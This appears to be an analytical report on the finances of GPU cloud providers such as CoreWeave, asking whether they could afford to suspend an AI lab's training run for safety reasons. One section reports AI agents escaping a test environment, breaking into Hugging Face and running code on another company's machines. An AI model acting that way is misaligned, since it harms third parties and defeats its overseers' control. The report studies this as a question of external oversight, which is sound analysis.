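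In October 2026 investors sold CoreWeave's bonds heavily. By late November those due in 2031 were trading at about 74 cents on the dollar, a yield of 17.9%. CoreWeave expected to pay only 7% to 7.5% on its next loan, which was backed by a customer contract with Meta. The gap of more than ten percentage points is partly because equipment also secured the loan, and partly because lenders trusted Meta to pay more than they trusted CoreWeave. One analyst called CoreWeave "a structurally challenged business", Dina reported.

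Management responded by ruling out new unsecured borrowing at those yields through 2027. The company plans to rely on contract-backed loans, customer prepayments, supplier credit and its own cash flow. CoreWeave's revenue has become much less concentrated since early 2025, but revenue shares alone don't show that its access to affordable funding now depends more on its customers' contracts.

The bonds also make a cash trap more dangerous. CoreWeave pays its bondholders partly from the money left in each deal after that deal's lenders are paid. At the end of September it had about $11 billion of principal due in 2027, up from $6.2 billion three months earlier. Cape Fear estimates that 43% to 62% of this falls outside the customer deals. If a suspension trapped the spare cash in one or two large deals, CoreWeave could have trouble paying creditors who had no connection with the suspended customer.

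### Customers as creditors

CoreWeave's management told investors in November that customers had paid in advance on 70% of its deals in 2026, and that some had paid the full value of the contract. These customers are in effect lending to CoreWeave, which owes them computing time and may have to return the money if it doesn't deliver.

Meta's agreement entitles it to a refund of unused prepaid fees if the contract is terminated, and of all prepaid fees if an event outside CoreWeave's control delays delivery for too long. CoreWeave has usually spent much of the money on construction by then. It may have some protection if the customer is at fault, because it can deduct what the customer owes for a breach from the prepaid amounts.

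Prepayments are less secure for a provider when customers can cancel their contracts, because they may ask for the money back. In the third quarter of 2026, CoreWeave moved $1.9 billion of prepaid money out of deferred revenue, which is money for services a company has still to deliver, "as contracts became cancellable". It had made a similar change for $1.3 billion earlier in the year. CoreWeave had not disclosed any refund, termination or cash trap by late November, and it reported that it was meeting the conditions of its loans.

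A customer that has paid in advance has less money to withhold during a suspension, and a deal without a bank loan has no lender to object. But if the customer can cancel and claim a refund, CoreWeave might have to repay several years' fees at once, whereas a bank loan is normally repaid in instalments. CoreWeave would also owe the refund to the customer it had suspended, so it could not ask a neutral lender for patience.

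Some customers now also invest in CoreWeave. In December 2026 CoreWeave announced more than $9.5 billion in new funding. *CoreWeave, Who Borrowed, and Who Pays* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) breaks down the total, which included the $4.3 billion loan for Meta's equipment and a prepayment of more than $1.5 billion from an unnamed new customer. Another $3 billion came from Jane Street, a trading firm that was buying a stake in the company and also had a $6 billion contract for CoreWeave's computing power. Trading firms are unlikely to be training the models that worry safety researchers most, but if an AI laboratory invested in the same way, a dispute over one training run could threaten CoreWeave's income, debts and share capital together.

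### How Nebius, Lambda and Crusoe raise money

Nebius has relied more on shares and convertible bonds. It raised more than $4 billion this way in September 2025, soon after signing its Microsoft contract. Holders of convertible bonds can't normally veto individual customer contracts, so Nebius may have had more freedom than CoreWeave at that point. But it also told investors it would pay for the capacity for Microsoft partly with debt secured on the contract, at interest rates that Microsoft's strong credit would lower. Any such debt would probably carry restrictions like CoreWeave's.

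Lambda borrowed $500 million in 2024 through a special-purpose company, in a deal led by the Australian bank Macquarie. It secured the loan on its processors and the income from renting them out. Many of Lambda's customers were small at the time, so the lenders had little reason to care if it suspended any one of them. Lambda's 2025 agreement with Microsoft is large enough to support a separate loan, which would be much more like CoreWeave's. Lambda also raised about $1.5 billion from shareholders that November, which it doesn't have to repay if a customer leaves.

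Crusoe finances its data-centre campus in Abilene more like a property developer. It owns the site through a joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl and another partner, and JPMorgan provided most of the debt. The lenders expect to be repaid from the rent Oracle pays for the buildings. Oracle presumably owes this rent whether or not OpenAI's machines are running, so if Oracle suspended a training run there, Crusoe's lenders might not be affected at all. Oracle would lose OpenAI's fees, but it has a large software business to help absorb the loss.

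For its own GPU cloud, Crusoe has borrowed against equipment and, in 2025, arranged a $750 million credit line with the investment firm Brookfield. As a private company, it doesn't have to publish its loan agreements. A regulator that wanted to know whether Crusoe could suspend a particular customer would have to ask to see the agreements.

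## Working out what a suspension would cost

OpenAI's three orders from CoreWeave are worth up to $22.4 billion. Spread evenly over the five and a half years to the end of May 2031, that is about $340 million a month. CoreWeave's net interest expense in the third quarter of 2026 was about $282 million a month, so OpenAI's payments alone would have covered it.

They may not cover it for much longer. CoreWeave expects interest of $1.05 billion to $1.15 billion in the fourth quarter, or at least $350 million a month (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*).

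This comparison gives a sense of scale, but it isn't enough to tell whether CoreWeave could afford a suspension. Other customers would still be paying about $880 million a month, though lost fees may not be the largest cost.

### A simple model

The cost of a suspension to the provider is

$$C = F + D + p_L L + O - R$$

- $F$ is the fees the provider loses while the machines are off.
- $D$ is the damages it pays for breaking the contract.
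- $p_L$ is the probability of a loan default that the lenders don't simply waive, and $L$ is what that default would cost.
- $O$ is the expected loss of future business with the customer.
- $R$ is what the machines earn from someone else in the meantime.

The benefit is

$$B = q \times s \times A$$

where $q$ is the probability that the danger is real, $s$ is the probability that the suspension would prevent the harm if it is, and $A$ is the liability and reputational damage that the provider would then avoid. A provider that cares only about its own finances suspends the run if $B$ is larger than $C$.

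### CoreWeave acting on its own judgment

Suppose CoreWeave cuts off all the machines OpenAI rents from it directly, without a court order and therefore in breach of the published agreement. All the capacity has been delivered, and OpenAI owes no fees while the machines are off. This estimate leaves out the small amount CoreWeave saves on electricity and does not discount future sums.

| Part of the cost | Assumption | 30 days | 90 days |
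|---|---|---|---|
| Lost fees | $340 million a month | $340m | $1,020m |
| Damages | OpenAI rents replacements at 37.5% above its contract price and recovers the difference | $130m | $380m |
| Loan default | 10% chance (30 days) or 50% chance (90 days) of losing $500 million | $50m | $250m |
| Future business | 10% chance (30 days) or 40% chance (90 days) of losing $4.35 billion | $435m | $1,740m |
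| Earnings from other customers | None | $0 | $0 |
| **Total** | | **$955m** | **$3,390m** |

The 37.5% combines CoreWeave's price rises of about 25% in July 2026 and another 10% later in the quarter. OpenAI's price per chip is confidential, so the gap could be larger or smaller. If a court found wilful misconduct, CoreWeave might also have to pay for OpenAI's lost revenue, which could be far more than $130 million.

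The default figure assumes that the lenders behind OpenAI's contract demand repayment of the $2.3 billion they are owed. CoreWeave pays an average of 7.9% on its debt, according to Global Data Center Hub, and its bonds were yielding 17.9% in late November. Refinancing at ten percentage points more, on a balance that shrinks over four years, would cost about $460 million in extra interest, plus fees.

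The jump from 10% to 50% reflects that loan's billing test, which covers three months at a time. A month without bills would lower the results of three tests in a row and use up all the top-ups CoreWeave is allowed to make with its own money. In a 90-day suspension, CoreWeave would probably fail five tests in a row and would then need the lenders to be lenient.

The estimate for future business assumes that OpenAI terminates, which removes about $18 billion of remaining fees. If CoreWeave eventually replaces 80% of this, it loses $3.6 billion. It also loses one future order of about $7.5 billion, the average of OpenAI's three so far. At a 10% adjusted operating margin, roughly CoreWeave's current level, that order would have earned $750 million.

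The probabilities in the table are guesses, and readers may want to substitute their own. But it is hard to find plausible values that make lost fees the main cost of a long suspension. Even a three-day suspension, which would cost $34 million in fees, would cost another $87 million in expected future business if it raised the chance of OpenAI leaving by two percentage points.

### What CoreWeave would gain

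CoreWeave's shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth. In early 2026 CoreWeave sold 23 million new shares privately for just under $2 billion, according to its quarterly report. At that price, about $86 a share, the company was worth around $47 billion. The share price has moved since, but $47 billion is a rough ceiling for $A$.

The true figure is probably much lower. OpenAI has promised to cover third-party claims arising from its unlawful use of the service, and a company that only rented out the machines might not be liable anyway. Suppose a disaster traced to CoreWeave's machines cost the company a tenth of its value, or $4.7 billion, mostly through lost customers and hostile regulation. A 30-day suspension would then be worth its cost to CoreWeave only if $q \times s$ were above about 20%, and a 90-day suspension only if it were above 72%.

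CoreWeave could reach 20% if it saw a 50% chance of the danger and a 40% chance that a suspension would prevent the harm. Few outside reports would justify that much confidence. Reaching 72% would require higher probabilities, such as 85% for each.

The public has much more at stake than CoreWeave. A 1% chance of preventing $100 billion of damage is worth $1 billion, slightly more than the 30-day suspension would cost CoreWeave. So a suspension could be worth more to the public than it costs the company and still be a bad decision for shareholders. CoreWeave's directors may care about more than the share price, but they would have to explain the loss to people who might not.

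### Changing the circumstances

| Case | 30 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave suspends OpenAI on its own judgment | $955m | $3,390m |
| A court or regulator compels the suspension, and fees stop | $477m | $1,705m |
| A court or regulator compels it solely because OpenAI broke the agreement, and fees continue | $97m | $485m |
| CoreWeave suspends a customer that supplies 5% of its revenue | $162m | $564m |

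A compelled suspension costs about half as much. CoreWeave has the right to comply, so it owes no damages, and OpenAI has less reason to blame it. In the table, the chance of OpenAI leaving is 2% after 30 days and 10% after 90. The default risk there is unchanged, because lenders lose the same income whoever ordered the suspension. CoreWeave has no real choice, since defying a court would bring further penalties.

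If the fees continue, most of the remaining cost disappears. In the third row, the risk of a costly default falls to 2% and 10% because the billing test would still be met, while the smaller risk of OpenAI leaving remains. An agreed pause would cost CoreWeave even less, possibly nothing, because OpenAI would keep paying and nobody would be in breach.

For the small customer, the fees are $61 million a month, and damages and future business shrink in proportion. Its contract is assumed to be one of many behind a larger loan, so suspending it creates no separate risk of default. If a disaster would still cost CoreWeave $4.7 billion, a 30-day suspension would be worth its cost at $q \times s$ of only 3.4%. However, a customer paying $61 million a month is less likely to be training a frontier model.

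A suspension might also delay fees instead of eliminating them. In 2025 a data-centre developer's delays held up one of CoreWeave's deliveries. The customer agreed to take the capacity later and extend the contract, so CoreWeave kept the contract's full value (Fortune, 2025). If OpenAI agreed to add a lost month to the end of its contract, four and a half years away, the delay would cost CoreWeave about $100 million at its average borrowing rate, compared with $340 million for losing the month entirely. But a customer may be less forgiving of a deliberate suspension than of a developer's delay.

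### Risks to the whole company

A default could spread well beyond OpenAI's loan. Lenders can pursue CoreWeave itself for $41.6 billion of its debt. If the company were worth $47 billion, each percentage point increase in the risk of shareholders losing everything would add an expected cost of $470 million. An increase of two percentage points would double the cost of the 30-day suspension.

In the short term, CoreWeave probably has enough cash to replace OpenAI's fees. It told investors that it had more than $6.9 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of June 2026, although some of this was restricted. Ninety days without OpenAI would use up about $1 billion.

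CoreWeave is spending money much faster than it earns it. In the third quarter it took in $2.0 billion from operations and spent $9.4 billion on equipment. It was counting on about $9 billion of customer prepayments and deposits over the following three months. If other customers saw the suspension and held back a third of that until they had renegotiated their contracts, CoreWeave would be short $3 billion, or nearly nine months of OpenAI's fees. This risk isn't in the table, but it could easily be the largest cost.

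### Could someone else rent the machines?

Demand for processors is the best reason to think these cost estimates are too high. CoreWeave called its near-term capacity "effectively sold out" in August 2026, and it recently rented out some A100s, a model from 2020, on a contract running into 2029. Prices for its older Ampere and Hopper chips were 30% to 50% higher in the third quarter than in the second, according to Global Data Center Hub.

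If OpenAI left and CoreWeave could charge 37.5% more for the same machines, CoreWeave would need to rent out only 73% of them to replace the income, and it might even be better off. On this view, the $4.35 billion loss in the model would not occur, and the cost of suspending OpenAI would fall to $520 million for 30 days and $1.65 billion for 90.

It is less certain how quickly CoreWeave could find new customers. It would have to wipe and test the machines, and few customers could take the whole cluster. It could split the cluster among smaller ones or use it for its own managed inference service, whose growth it says is limited only by capacity. But CoreWeave expected $250 million a year from that service, only 6% of the $4.1 billion a year OpenAI would have been paying.

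CoreWeave can't rent out the machines during a suspension, because the published agreement allows resale only after termination and a transition period. Some of its loans add further restrictions. So in the model $R$ stays at zero for the whole suspension, however many customers are waiting.

Scarcity therefore reduces the cost to CoreWeave of losing OpenAI permanently, but does little to reduce the cost of a temporary suspension. It may even make a suspension more expensive, because the higher prices that would help CoreWeave replace OpenAI would also increase what OpenAI has to pay for replacement machines, which would increase its claim for damages.

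High prices may not last either. Global Data Center Hub attributes part of CoreWeave's recent profit to scarcity, which it expects to end once supply catches up. OpenAI's orders run until 2031, so a lender estimating the cost of losing them has to guess what four-year-old processors will rent for at the end of the decade.

### Nvidia's promise to buy unsold capacity

Nvidia has agreed to buy capacity that CoreWeave's customers don't use, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion. According to Bloomberg Law's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025), the arrangement dates from April 2023 and runs until April 2032, and Nvidia described its purpose as ensuring that computing capacity is available when needed.

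Whether Nvidia would have to pay for OpenAI's machines during a dispute depends on what counts as unsold. *Nvidia commits $6.3B for CoreWeave's unused cloud capacity* (Tomás, 2025) quotes CoreWeave's description of the deal, which requires Nvidia to buy the "residual unsold capacity" when capacity is "not fully utilized by its own customers". Machines that CoreWeave has switched off could count as not fully utilized, but OpenAI's machines are still sold. CoreWeave must also be able to deliver the service to Nvidia, which it can't do while it is holding the machines for OpenAI.

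Nvidia's commitment therefore almost certainly wouldn't help during a suspension. It might help after a termination, because the machines would then be unsold in the ordinary sense, and CoreWeave's description of the agreement doesn't exclude capacity freed by CoreWeave's own conduct. The full agreement could contain such an exclusion, and it also has termination provisions that the description mentions but doesn't explain.

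Nvidia's $6.3 billion commitment is also too small to replace OpenAI's fees. Spread evenly from September 2025, it comes to about $80 million a month, less than a quarter of what OpenAI pays. If Nvidia had to take all of OpenAI's capacity at OpenAI's price, the money would last about a year and a half.

CoreWeave could at least show its lenders Nvidia's commitment as evidence that the machines would earn something. But the lenders might worry that the downturn that had driven other customers away would also put pressure on Nvidia, which supplies CoreWeave's chips and owned close to 13% of the company in August 2026.

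Lambda has a different arrangement with Nvidia, which rents back up to 18,000 of its own GPUs from Lambda over five years for $1.5 billion. The deal gives Lambda another large customer, but it doesn't commit Nvidia to renting capacity that Lambda's other customers leave unused.

### Hold-up

A seller that has invested heavily for one buyer can face what economists call "hold-up". Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian explained it in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (1978) with the example of a printing press. Its owner rents it to a publisher for $5,500 a day. Running the press costs $1,500 a day, and the purchase price, spread over its life, adds $4,000 a day, so the owner just breaks even.

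If the next most interested publisher would pay only $3,500 a day, the first publisher can demand a discount of almost $2,000 a day once the owner has installed the press. The owner would never have bought the press for that rent, but the money is already spent, and accepting the discount is better than switching publishers. Klein and his co-authors called the $2,000 an appropriable quasi-rent. It is the limit on what the customer can extract from the seller, and it depends on what the second-best customer would pay rather than on what the press cost.

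Oliver Williamson called the same change a "fundamental transformation" in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985). Many suppliers may compete for a contract, but once the winner has invested, it and the buyer have only each other to deal with.

A GPU cloud's dependence on its largest customer varies with what the next-best customer would pay for the same machines. Nvidia's processors are standard products that many AI companies want, and in late 2026 the next-best customer might well pay CoreWeave more than OpenAI does. By the printing-press test, CoreWeave's appropriable quasi-rent would then be zero, and OpenAI would have little leverage over it. In a glut, the same machines might rent for half OpenAI's price, which would put half the fees CoreWeave receives from OpenAI at risk.

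But CoreWeave's contracts and loans can tie a standard machine to one customer almost as firmly as custom engineering would. If lenders have financed equipment on the strength of OpenAI's contract, CoreWeave can't easily switch that equipment to another lab, even one that would pay the same. Because the quasi-rent comes from these agreements, the open-market price of a GPU understates it.

Suspending a customer would put CoreWeave at much greater risk in the first year of a typical five-year contract than in the last. CoreWeave told investors that such a contract requires most of the spending before the customer pays much, but that by the end the customer's fees have repaid the debt on the equipment. CoreWeave then owns the machines outright and can rent them to anyone. Most of OpenAI's payments to CoreWeave are still to come.

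Take-or-pay terms are the usual protection against hold-up, because a customer that has to pay anyway can't threaten to leave the machines idle. But they don't help CoreWeave if it switches the machines off itself.

### The lab can be held up too

OpenAI also has a lot to lose once a training run has started. It has prepared its software for these machines, promised products that depend on the result, and can't count on finding tens of thousands of free processors elsewhere. A provider with a vague right to suspend could threaten suspension to get a higher price.

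That threat is more tempting when rental prices have risen. If OpenAI is paying 2025 prices for machines that CoreWeave could now rent out for a third more, CoreWeave has a financial reason to find fault with OpenAI's conduct. A court would struggle to tell a sincere safety concern from a pretext. Even a lab with nothing to hide therefore has a good reason to insist on a strict suspension clause.

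In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued that ownership is the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. CoreWeave still owns the machines, but it gave most of that right to OpenAI by promising not to suspend "for any reason" outside a short list. Without that promise, CoreWeave could normally have decided how to respond to an unexpected danger.

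The theory can make hold-up sound more common than it is. The best-known example in the 1978 paper is a dispute between General Motors and Fisher Body, its supplier of car bodies. Ronald Coase reexamined the records in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors* (2000) and concluded that the hold-up had never happened. Companies that expect to do business again have reason not to exploit each other, and OpenAI placed two more orders with CoreWeave within seven months of the first.

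OpenAI's dependence on CoreWeave gives CoreWeave some leverage, but that leverage would be most useful before a suspension. If OpenAI believed that CoreWeave might switch off the machines, and that replacing them would take months, it would have a strong reason to agree to a short pause. After a suspension, OpenAI would start moving its work elsewhere, which would make CoreWeave's next threat less effective.

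A threat is only useful if OpenAI believes it, though. OpenAI can estimate CoreWeave's losses about as well as anyone can. If it concludes that CoreWeave would lose a billion dollars to prevent a harm whose expected cost to CoreWeave is much smaller, it may well refuse, expecting CoreWeave not to follow through. CoreWeave's private request would be more persuasive if there were a credible prospect of a regulator getting involved.

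### When the lab can move the run

Besides CoreWeave, OpenAI uses capacity from Microsoft and Oracle, and it signed a $38 billion agreement with Amazon in November 2025. If OpenAI could continue a suspended run on one of these companies' machines, CoreWeave would bear the full cost of the suspension but do little to stop the run.

Labs regularly save the state of a training run in files called checkpoints so that a hardware fault doesn't force them to start again. A checkpoint for a trillion-parameter model might take up about 14 terabytes, which would take roughly three hours to send over a 10-gigabit connection. If OpenAI keeps a recent copy outside CoreWeave's data centres, it may lose only a few hours or days of training, but if the only recent copy is on the suspended machines, it may have to resume from a much earlier point.

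Finding the machines would take longer than moving the files. With near-term capacity sold out, OpenAI might have to interrupt other work, such as a smaller training run or part of its service to users. It would also have to adapt its software if the new cluster used different chips or a different network, which could take weeks. A large lab that already has several clusters is still in a much better position than one that has to find its first replacement.

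The effect on the model is simple. If $m$ is the probability that the lab moves the run before the suspension has done any good, the benefit becomes

$$B = q \times s \times (1-m) \times A$$

Suppose the danger is 50% likely to be real and stopping the run completely would have an 80% chance of preventing the harm. A suspension that stops the run then has a 40% chance of preventing harm, twice the 20% needed for a 30-day suspension to pay. If the lab has a 50% chance of moving the run elsewhere, the figure falls to 20% and CoreWeave roughly breaks even. If that chance is 75%, the figure falls to 10% and CoreWeave loses money on average.

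Other providers could prevent the lab from moving its run by refusing it as well. If three providers were able to take over the run and each independently had a 50% chance of refusing, all three would refuse only 12.5% of the time. Each also has a reason to let the others refuse instead, because the company that accepts the run gets the fees, while everyone shares the benefit of stopping it.

In practice the providers' decisions wouldn't be independent. If CoreWeave publicly suspended OpenAI at a cost of several hundred million dollars, other providers would probably take the danger more seriously than if they had only read a report. They might ask OpenAI for an explanation before giving it more machines, and a regulator might start an investigation. The suspension could then be valuable even if OpenAI had spare capacity elsewhere, because it would alert people who could stop the run everywhere.

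The value of such a signal depends on how much the other providers learn from it. It would be convincing because it would be expensive for CoreWeave, and a purely commercial company would normally avoid it. But CoreWeave could hardly share what it had observed about the run without breaching confidentiality, so the other providers would have to decide how much to trust its judgment. If they thought CoreWeave was really trying to get out of an underpriced contract, they might offer OpenAI the machines.

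## What clouds and other dependent suppliers have done

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public case of a GPU cloud suspending or refusing service to a large AI customer on safety grounds, or threatening to do so. A small or quiet case could easily have escaped notice. The absence is still somewhat informative, because some providers had a reason to consider such action in 2026.

### The agent incidents of 2026

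In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Fortune (2026), the escape began around July 9 and OpenAI reportedly took a week to notice. The agents also ran code on machines belonging to Modal Labs, a cloud company for AI developers. Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, said that a customer had left a testing environment open to anyone on the internet, and that Modal's own platform "was not compromised in any way" (Axios, *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing*, 2026).

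That appears to be the only public response from a compute provider. It was about Modal's security and did not judge OpenAI, which is understandable because Modal hosted a victim. Other providers may have complained privately. OpenAI said the incident involved four accounts on four services and that it had seen no wider harm to the providers.

The companies that rented machines to OpenAI were in a better position to act, but none of them publicly restricted its access. Instead, OpenAI paused model training itself. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in late July that the attack had forced the pause, and *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs* (Deutscher, 2026) reported on it in August. By late September, OpenAI had paused training on its most capable models for a second time, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic were by then investigating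 tens of thousands of episodes in which their models had behaved unexpectedly. No provider is known to have restricted Anthropic over these episodes.

OpenAI's pauses make the providers' inaction weaker evidence about their willingness to suspend a run, because nobody needs to suspend a run that has already stopped. The pauses also show that a lab will sometimes stop its own training. But the first pause came after the break-in. A suspension would have been most useful in the week before OpenAI noticed the escape, when its providers presumably knew even less than OpenAI did.

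### Amazon's warning about Anthropic

Amazon came closest to acting against an AI lab it supplies. In June 2026 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who raised security concerns about Anthropic's two newest models with senior US officials, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters (*Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown*, The Straits Times, 2026). Jassy told the officials that researchers had used one of the models to get information for cyberattacks, according to Constantin's *Amazon's CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown* (2026). The order that led Anthropic to withdraw both models followed on June 12.

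Anthropic rents much of its computing power from Amazon, which has also invested billions of dollars in it. Amazon therefore had the technical means to suspend service but a large financial reason not to. No report suggests that it suspended service or made any threat. It took its concern to the government instead. Amazon didn't confirm the details but noted that large cloud providers regularly take part in security discussions, according to Ferra.ru's *Amazon предупреждал власти США о рисках новых моделей Anthropic* (2026), a Russian summary of the Reuters story.

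The case is only a partial precedent. The models were finished, so Amazon could learn about them without inspecting a training run. Amazon also develops competing models, so it may have had a commercial motive. The claim that Jassy's warning led to the order rests on anonymous sources and on the timing. Still, if the reports are right, a supplier with a lot of money at stake was willing to report its customer. CoreWeave's confidentiality terms would let it make such a report only with public information.

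Cloud companies said more about safety that September, when several AI executives called for a coordinated slowdown. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed "deliberate pacing", while Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that market forces were enough and no new rules were needed (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*), but neither offered to cut off any customers.

GPU clouds had more to lose from a slowdown than Microsoft did. The calls contributed to a sharp fall in their share prices, and the research firm Bernstein named CoreWeave as the company most exposed, according to Insider Monkey's *Bernstein Flags CoreWeave as Most Exposed to an AI Training Slowdown*. Customers still have to pay under existing contracts, so investors were presumably worried about future orders.

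### Why a private refusal would leave little trace

A GPU cloud that turned down an order for safety reasons wouldn't have to say so. With near-term capacity sold out, it could tell the lab that it had no machines available, and the lab might never learn the real reason. Even if the lab did know, it would be unlikely to want to announce that a supplier thought it reckless. The provider wouldn't want its other customers and its lenders to worry that it would turn down more orders.

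Disclosure rules would probably not make the refusal public either. US rules require a listed company to announce promptly when a major contract ends early, or when a default makes a large debt payable sooner. They have no equivalent requirement for a temporary suspension or an order that nobody signed. Lambda and Crusoe, as private companies, would have to disclose even less.

A long suspension of OpenAI would be much harder to hide than a short one, because thousands of machines would be idle, OpenAI's products might slow down, and CoreWeave would probably miss its revenue forecast. The lack of any public case is therefore good evidence that no GPU cloud has suspended a leading lab for months, but only weak evidence against quiet refusals or stoppages of a few hours.

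The number of opportunities matters too. Suppose a provider had good reason to suspend a lab publicly on four occasions in 2026. If providers would do so half the time, the chance of seeing no suspensions would be about 6%. If they would do so a quarter of the time, it would be about 32%. The record is evidence against the idea that providers are ready to suspend their largest customers, but it is too short to show whether they would do so rarely or never.

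### Amazon and Parler

Hyperscalers have cut off other kinds of customers, and the best-documented case is Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump. After the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, Amazon Web Services (AWS) gave Parler one day's notice that it would suspend its account. AWS cited 98 posts that encouraged violence and argued that Parler couldn't remove such content quickly enough.

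Amazon relied on its standard customer agreement and acceptable use policy to suspend Parler. Parler sued, arguing that Amazon owed it 30 days to fix any breach. That period applied to termination, while a separate clause let Amazon immediately suspend a customer in breach. In *Parler v. Amazon Web Services* (2021), a federal judge in Seattle refused to order Amazon to restore the service. Parler was offline for about five weeks and then returned with a smaller host.

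Parler reportedly paid Amazon about $300,000 a month. A year of payments at that rate would be less than 0.01% of the $45 billion in revenue that Amazon's cloud business made in 2020. Parler alleged that Amazon's real motive was to protect Twitter, a more valuable customer. The judge found almost no evidence of this, but any provider that cuts off one AI lab while serving its rivals should expect a similar accusation.

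### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In August 2025 the *Guardian*, working with two Israeli publications, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft opened a review, and in September it disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services because its terms prohibit using them for mass surveillance of civilians.

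Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the review had used Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts and internal messages, and not the customer's data. He thanked the *Guardian* for reporting based on sources with information that Microsoft couldn't access because of its privacy commitments. Microsoft therefore found enough grounds to act without seeing its customer's data, by checking an outside report against its own records. A GPU cloud's records would be less help, because storing huge volumes of audio is suspicious in a way that training a large model is not.

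The Associated Press had earlier reported that the whole Israeli defence ministry had a three-year contract with Microsoft worth $133 million. Averaged over three years, that would be about 0.02% of Microsoft's annual revenue, and the unit's share was smaller. Microsoft kept its other business with the ministry. It also faced pressure to act from employees who had protested for months.

The cut-off may have achieved little. The *Guardian* reported that the unit had moved the data within days of the first article and planned to transfer it to Amazon. An AI lab might also respond to a suspension by moving to another supplier, though moving a frontier training run would be much harder.

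### Does a small share of revenue explain these cases?

| Case | Trigger | Stated ground | Customer's likely share of the provider's revenue | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and WikiLeaks, 2010 | Publication of US diplomatic cables | Terms on content rights and harm to others | Negligible | WikiLeaks moved to other hosts |
| Amazon and Parler, 2021 | Posts encouraging violence | Acceptable use policy | Under 0.01% | Parler offline for about five weeks |
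| Microsoft and Nayara Energy, 2025 | EU sanctions on the Indian refiner | Compliance with sanctions | Negligible | Nayara sued; Microsoft restored service about a week later |
| Microsoft and Unit 8200, 2025 | Press investigation | Ban on mass surveillance of civilians | About 0.02% for the whole ministry | Some services disabled, other business kept |
| Google and Railway, 2026 | Suspicious activity | Not established | Probably under 0.1% | Outage of several hours |

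OpenAI's orders from CoreWeave, spread evenly, come to about 28% of CoreWeave's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. That is more than a thousand times the Israeli defence ministry's share of Microsoft's revenue.

The cases are consistent with clouds cutting off only customers whose revenue they can afford to lose, but they would look much the same if customer size made no difference. A hyperscaler has a very large number of customers, and nearly all of them supply a tiny part of its revenue, so almost any customer it suspended would be small. Testing whether size matters would require comparing how a provider treated large and small customers that had broken the same rule, and no such comparison is available.

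The *Guardian* reported in October 2025 that Israel's $1.2 billion Nimbus agreement with two other hyperscalers, Google and Amazon, bars them from cutting off the Israeli government, even if it breaks their terms of service. If so, a customer whose payments were a tiny fraction of either company's revenue obtained a promise much like OpenAI's. The government had asked several companies to bid. A customer may therefore be able to remove a provider's right to suspend service, whatever its share of revenue, by offering a large enough order while providers are competing for it.

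Providers can also suspend customers by mistake. Railway, which runs software for more than three million users, accused Google of "incorrectly placing our account in a suspended status", according to TechRadar's *We are livid and still trying to get all the details*. The outage also affected the workloads Railway kept on other clouds because its system depended on Google's, a weakness for which Railway accepted responsibility. The case gives labs another reason to insist on a clause like the one in OpenAI's agreement.

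### When the customer has the upper hand

Customers have used their power over GPU clouds more visibly than the clouds have used any power over customers. In March 2025, weeks before CoreWeave went public, the *Financial Times* reported that Microsoft had dropped some of its agreements with the company over delivery problems and missed deadlines. CoreWeave denied that any customer had cancelled a contract. Semafor then reported that Microsoft had declined an option to buy almost $12 billion of more capacity, which OpenAI took instead.

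That sum is close to the value of OpenAI's first contract, $11.9 billion, announced the same month. If both reports are accurate, CoreWeave was negotiating with OpenAI just after its dominant customer had turned down a huge order and just before it had to present itself to new shareholders, which would have been a poor time to insist on a right to suspend. This fits the view that the size and timing of the order helped OpenAI win such strict terms.

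When a CoreWeave delivery ran late in the autumn of 2025, the customer accepted a new schedule. CoreWeave still cut the top of its revenue forecast for the year from $5.35 billion to $5.15 billion, and its shares fell 6% in after-hours trading (Gerut, 2025, *CoreWeave’s earnings report highlights $56 billion in contracted revenue*). A dispute that CoreWeave started by suspending a customer would probably alarm investors more.

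In June 2026, Bloomberg (2026) reported that the GPU cloud Crusoe had been pushed aside at a planned AI data centre in Wyoming after Google raised concerns. The local utility announced that it was working directly with a potential customer and that the work had "not been paused". This suggests that the project could go ahead without Crusoe, though it would hardly do so without the customer.

CoreWeave's customers can also delay the advance payments that fund much of its construction. According to Global Data Center Hub, these payments came to $2.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, slightly more than CoreWeave's operations brought in. Its chief executive, Michael Intrator, expects customer prepayments and hardware partners such as Nvidia to meet most of the company's capital needs in 2027, according to Wheatley (2026), in *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*.

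### Auditors who depend on their clients' fees

There are too few cloud cut-offs to study statistically, but researchers have studied auditors in detail. A company pays an accounting firm to check its accounts, and the auditor may have to add a "going-concern" warning that the company might not survive the next year. If dependence on a client's fees discourages auditors from reporting bad news, they should issue fewer of these warnings to clients that pay them more.

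The American evidence for this is fairly weak. Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam examined 1,158 financially distressed companies, 96 of which had received their first warning, in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (2002). After controlling for financial condition, they found no significant link between the fees a company paid its auditor and its chance of receiving a warning.

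J. Kenneth Reynolds and Jere Francis looked at dependence more directly in *Does Size Matter?* (2000). A client that is vital to an accounting firm's local office may provide well under 1% of the whole firm's revenue, so they compared each client with others at the same office. The auditors were, if anything, stricter with larger clients. Reynolds and Francis thought this was because large clients bring a greater risk of lawsuits and damage to the firm's reputation.

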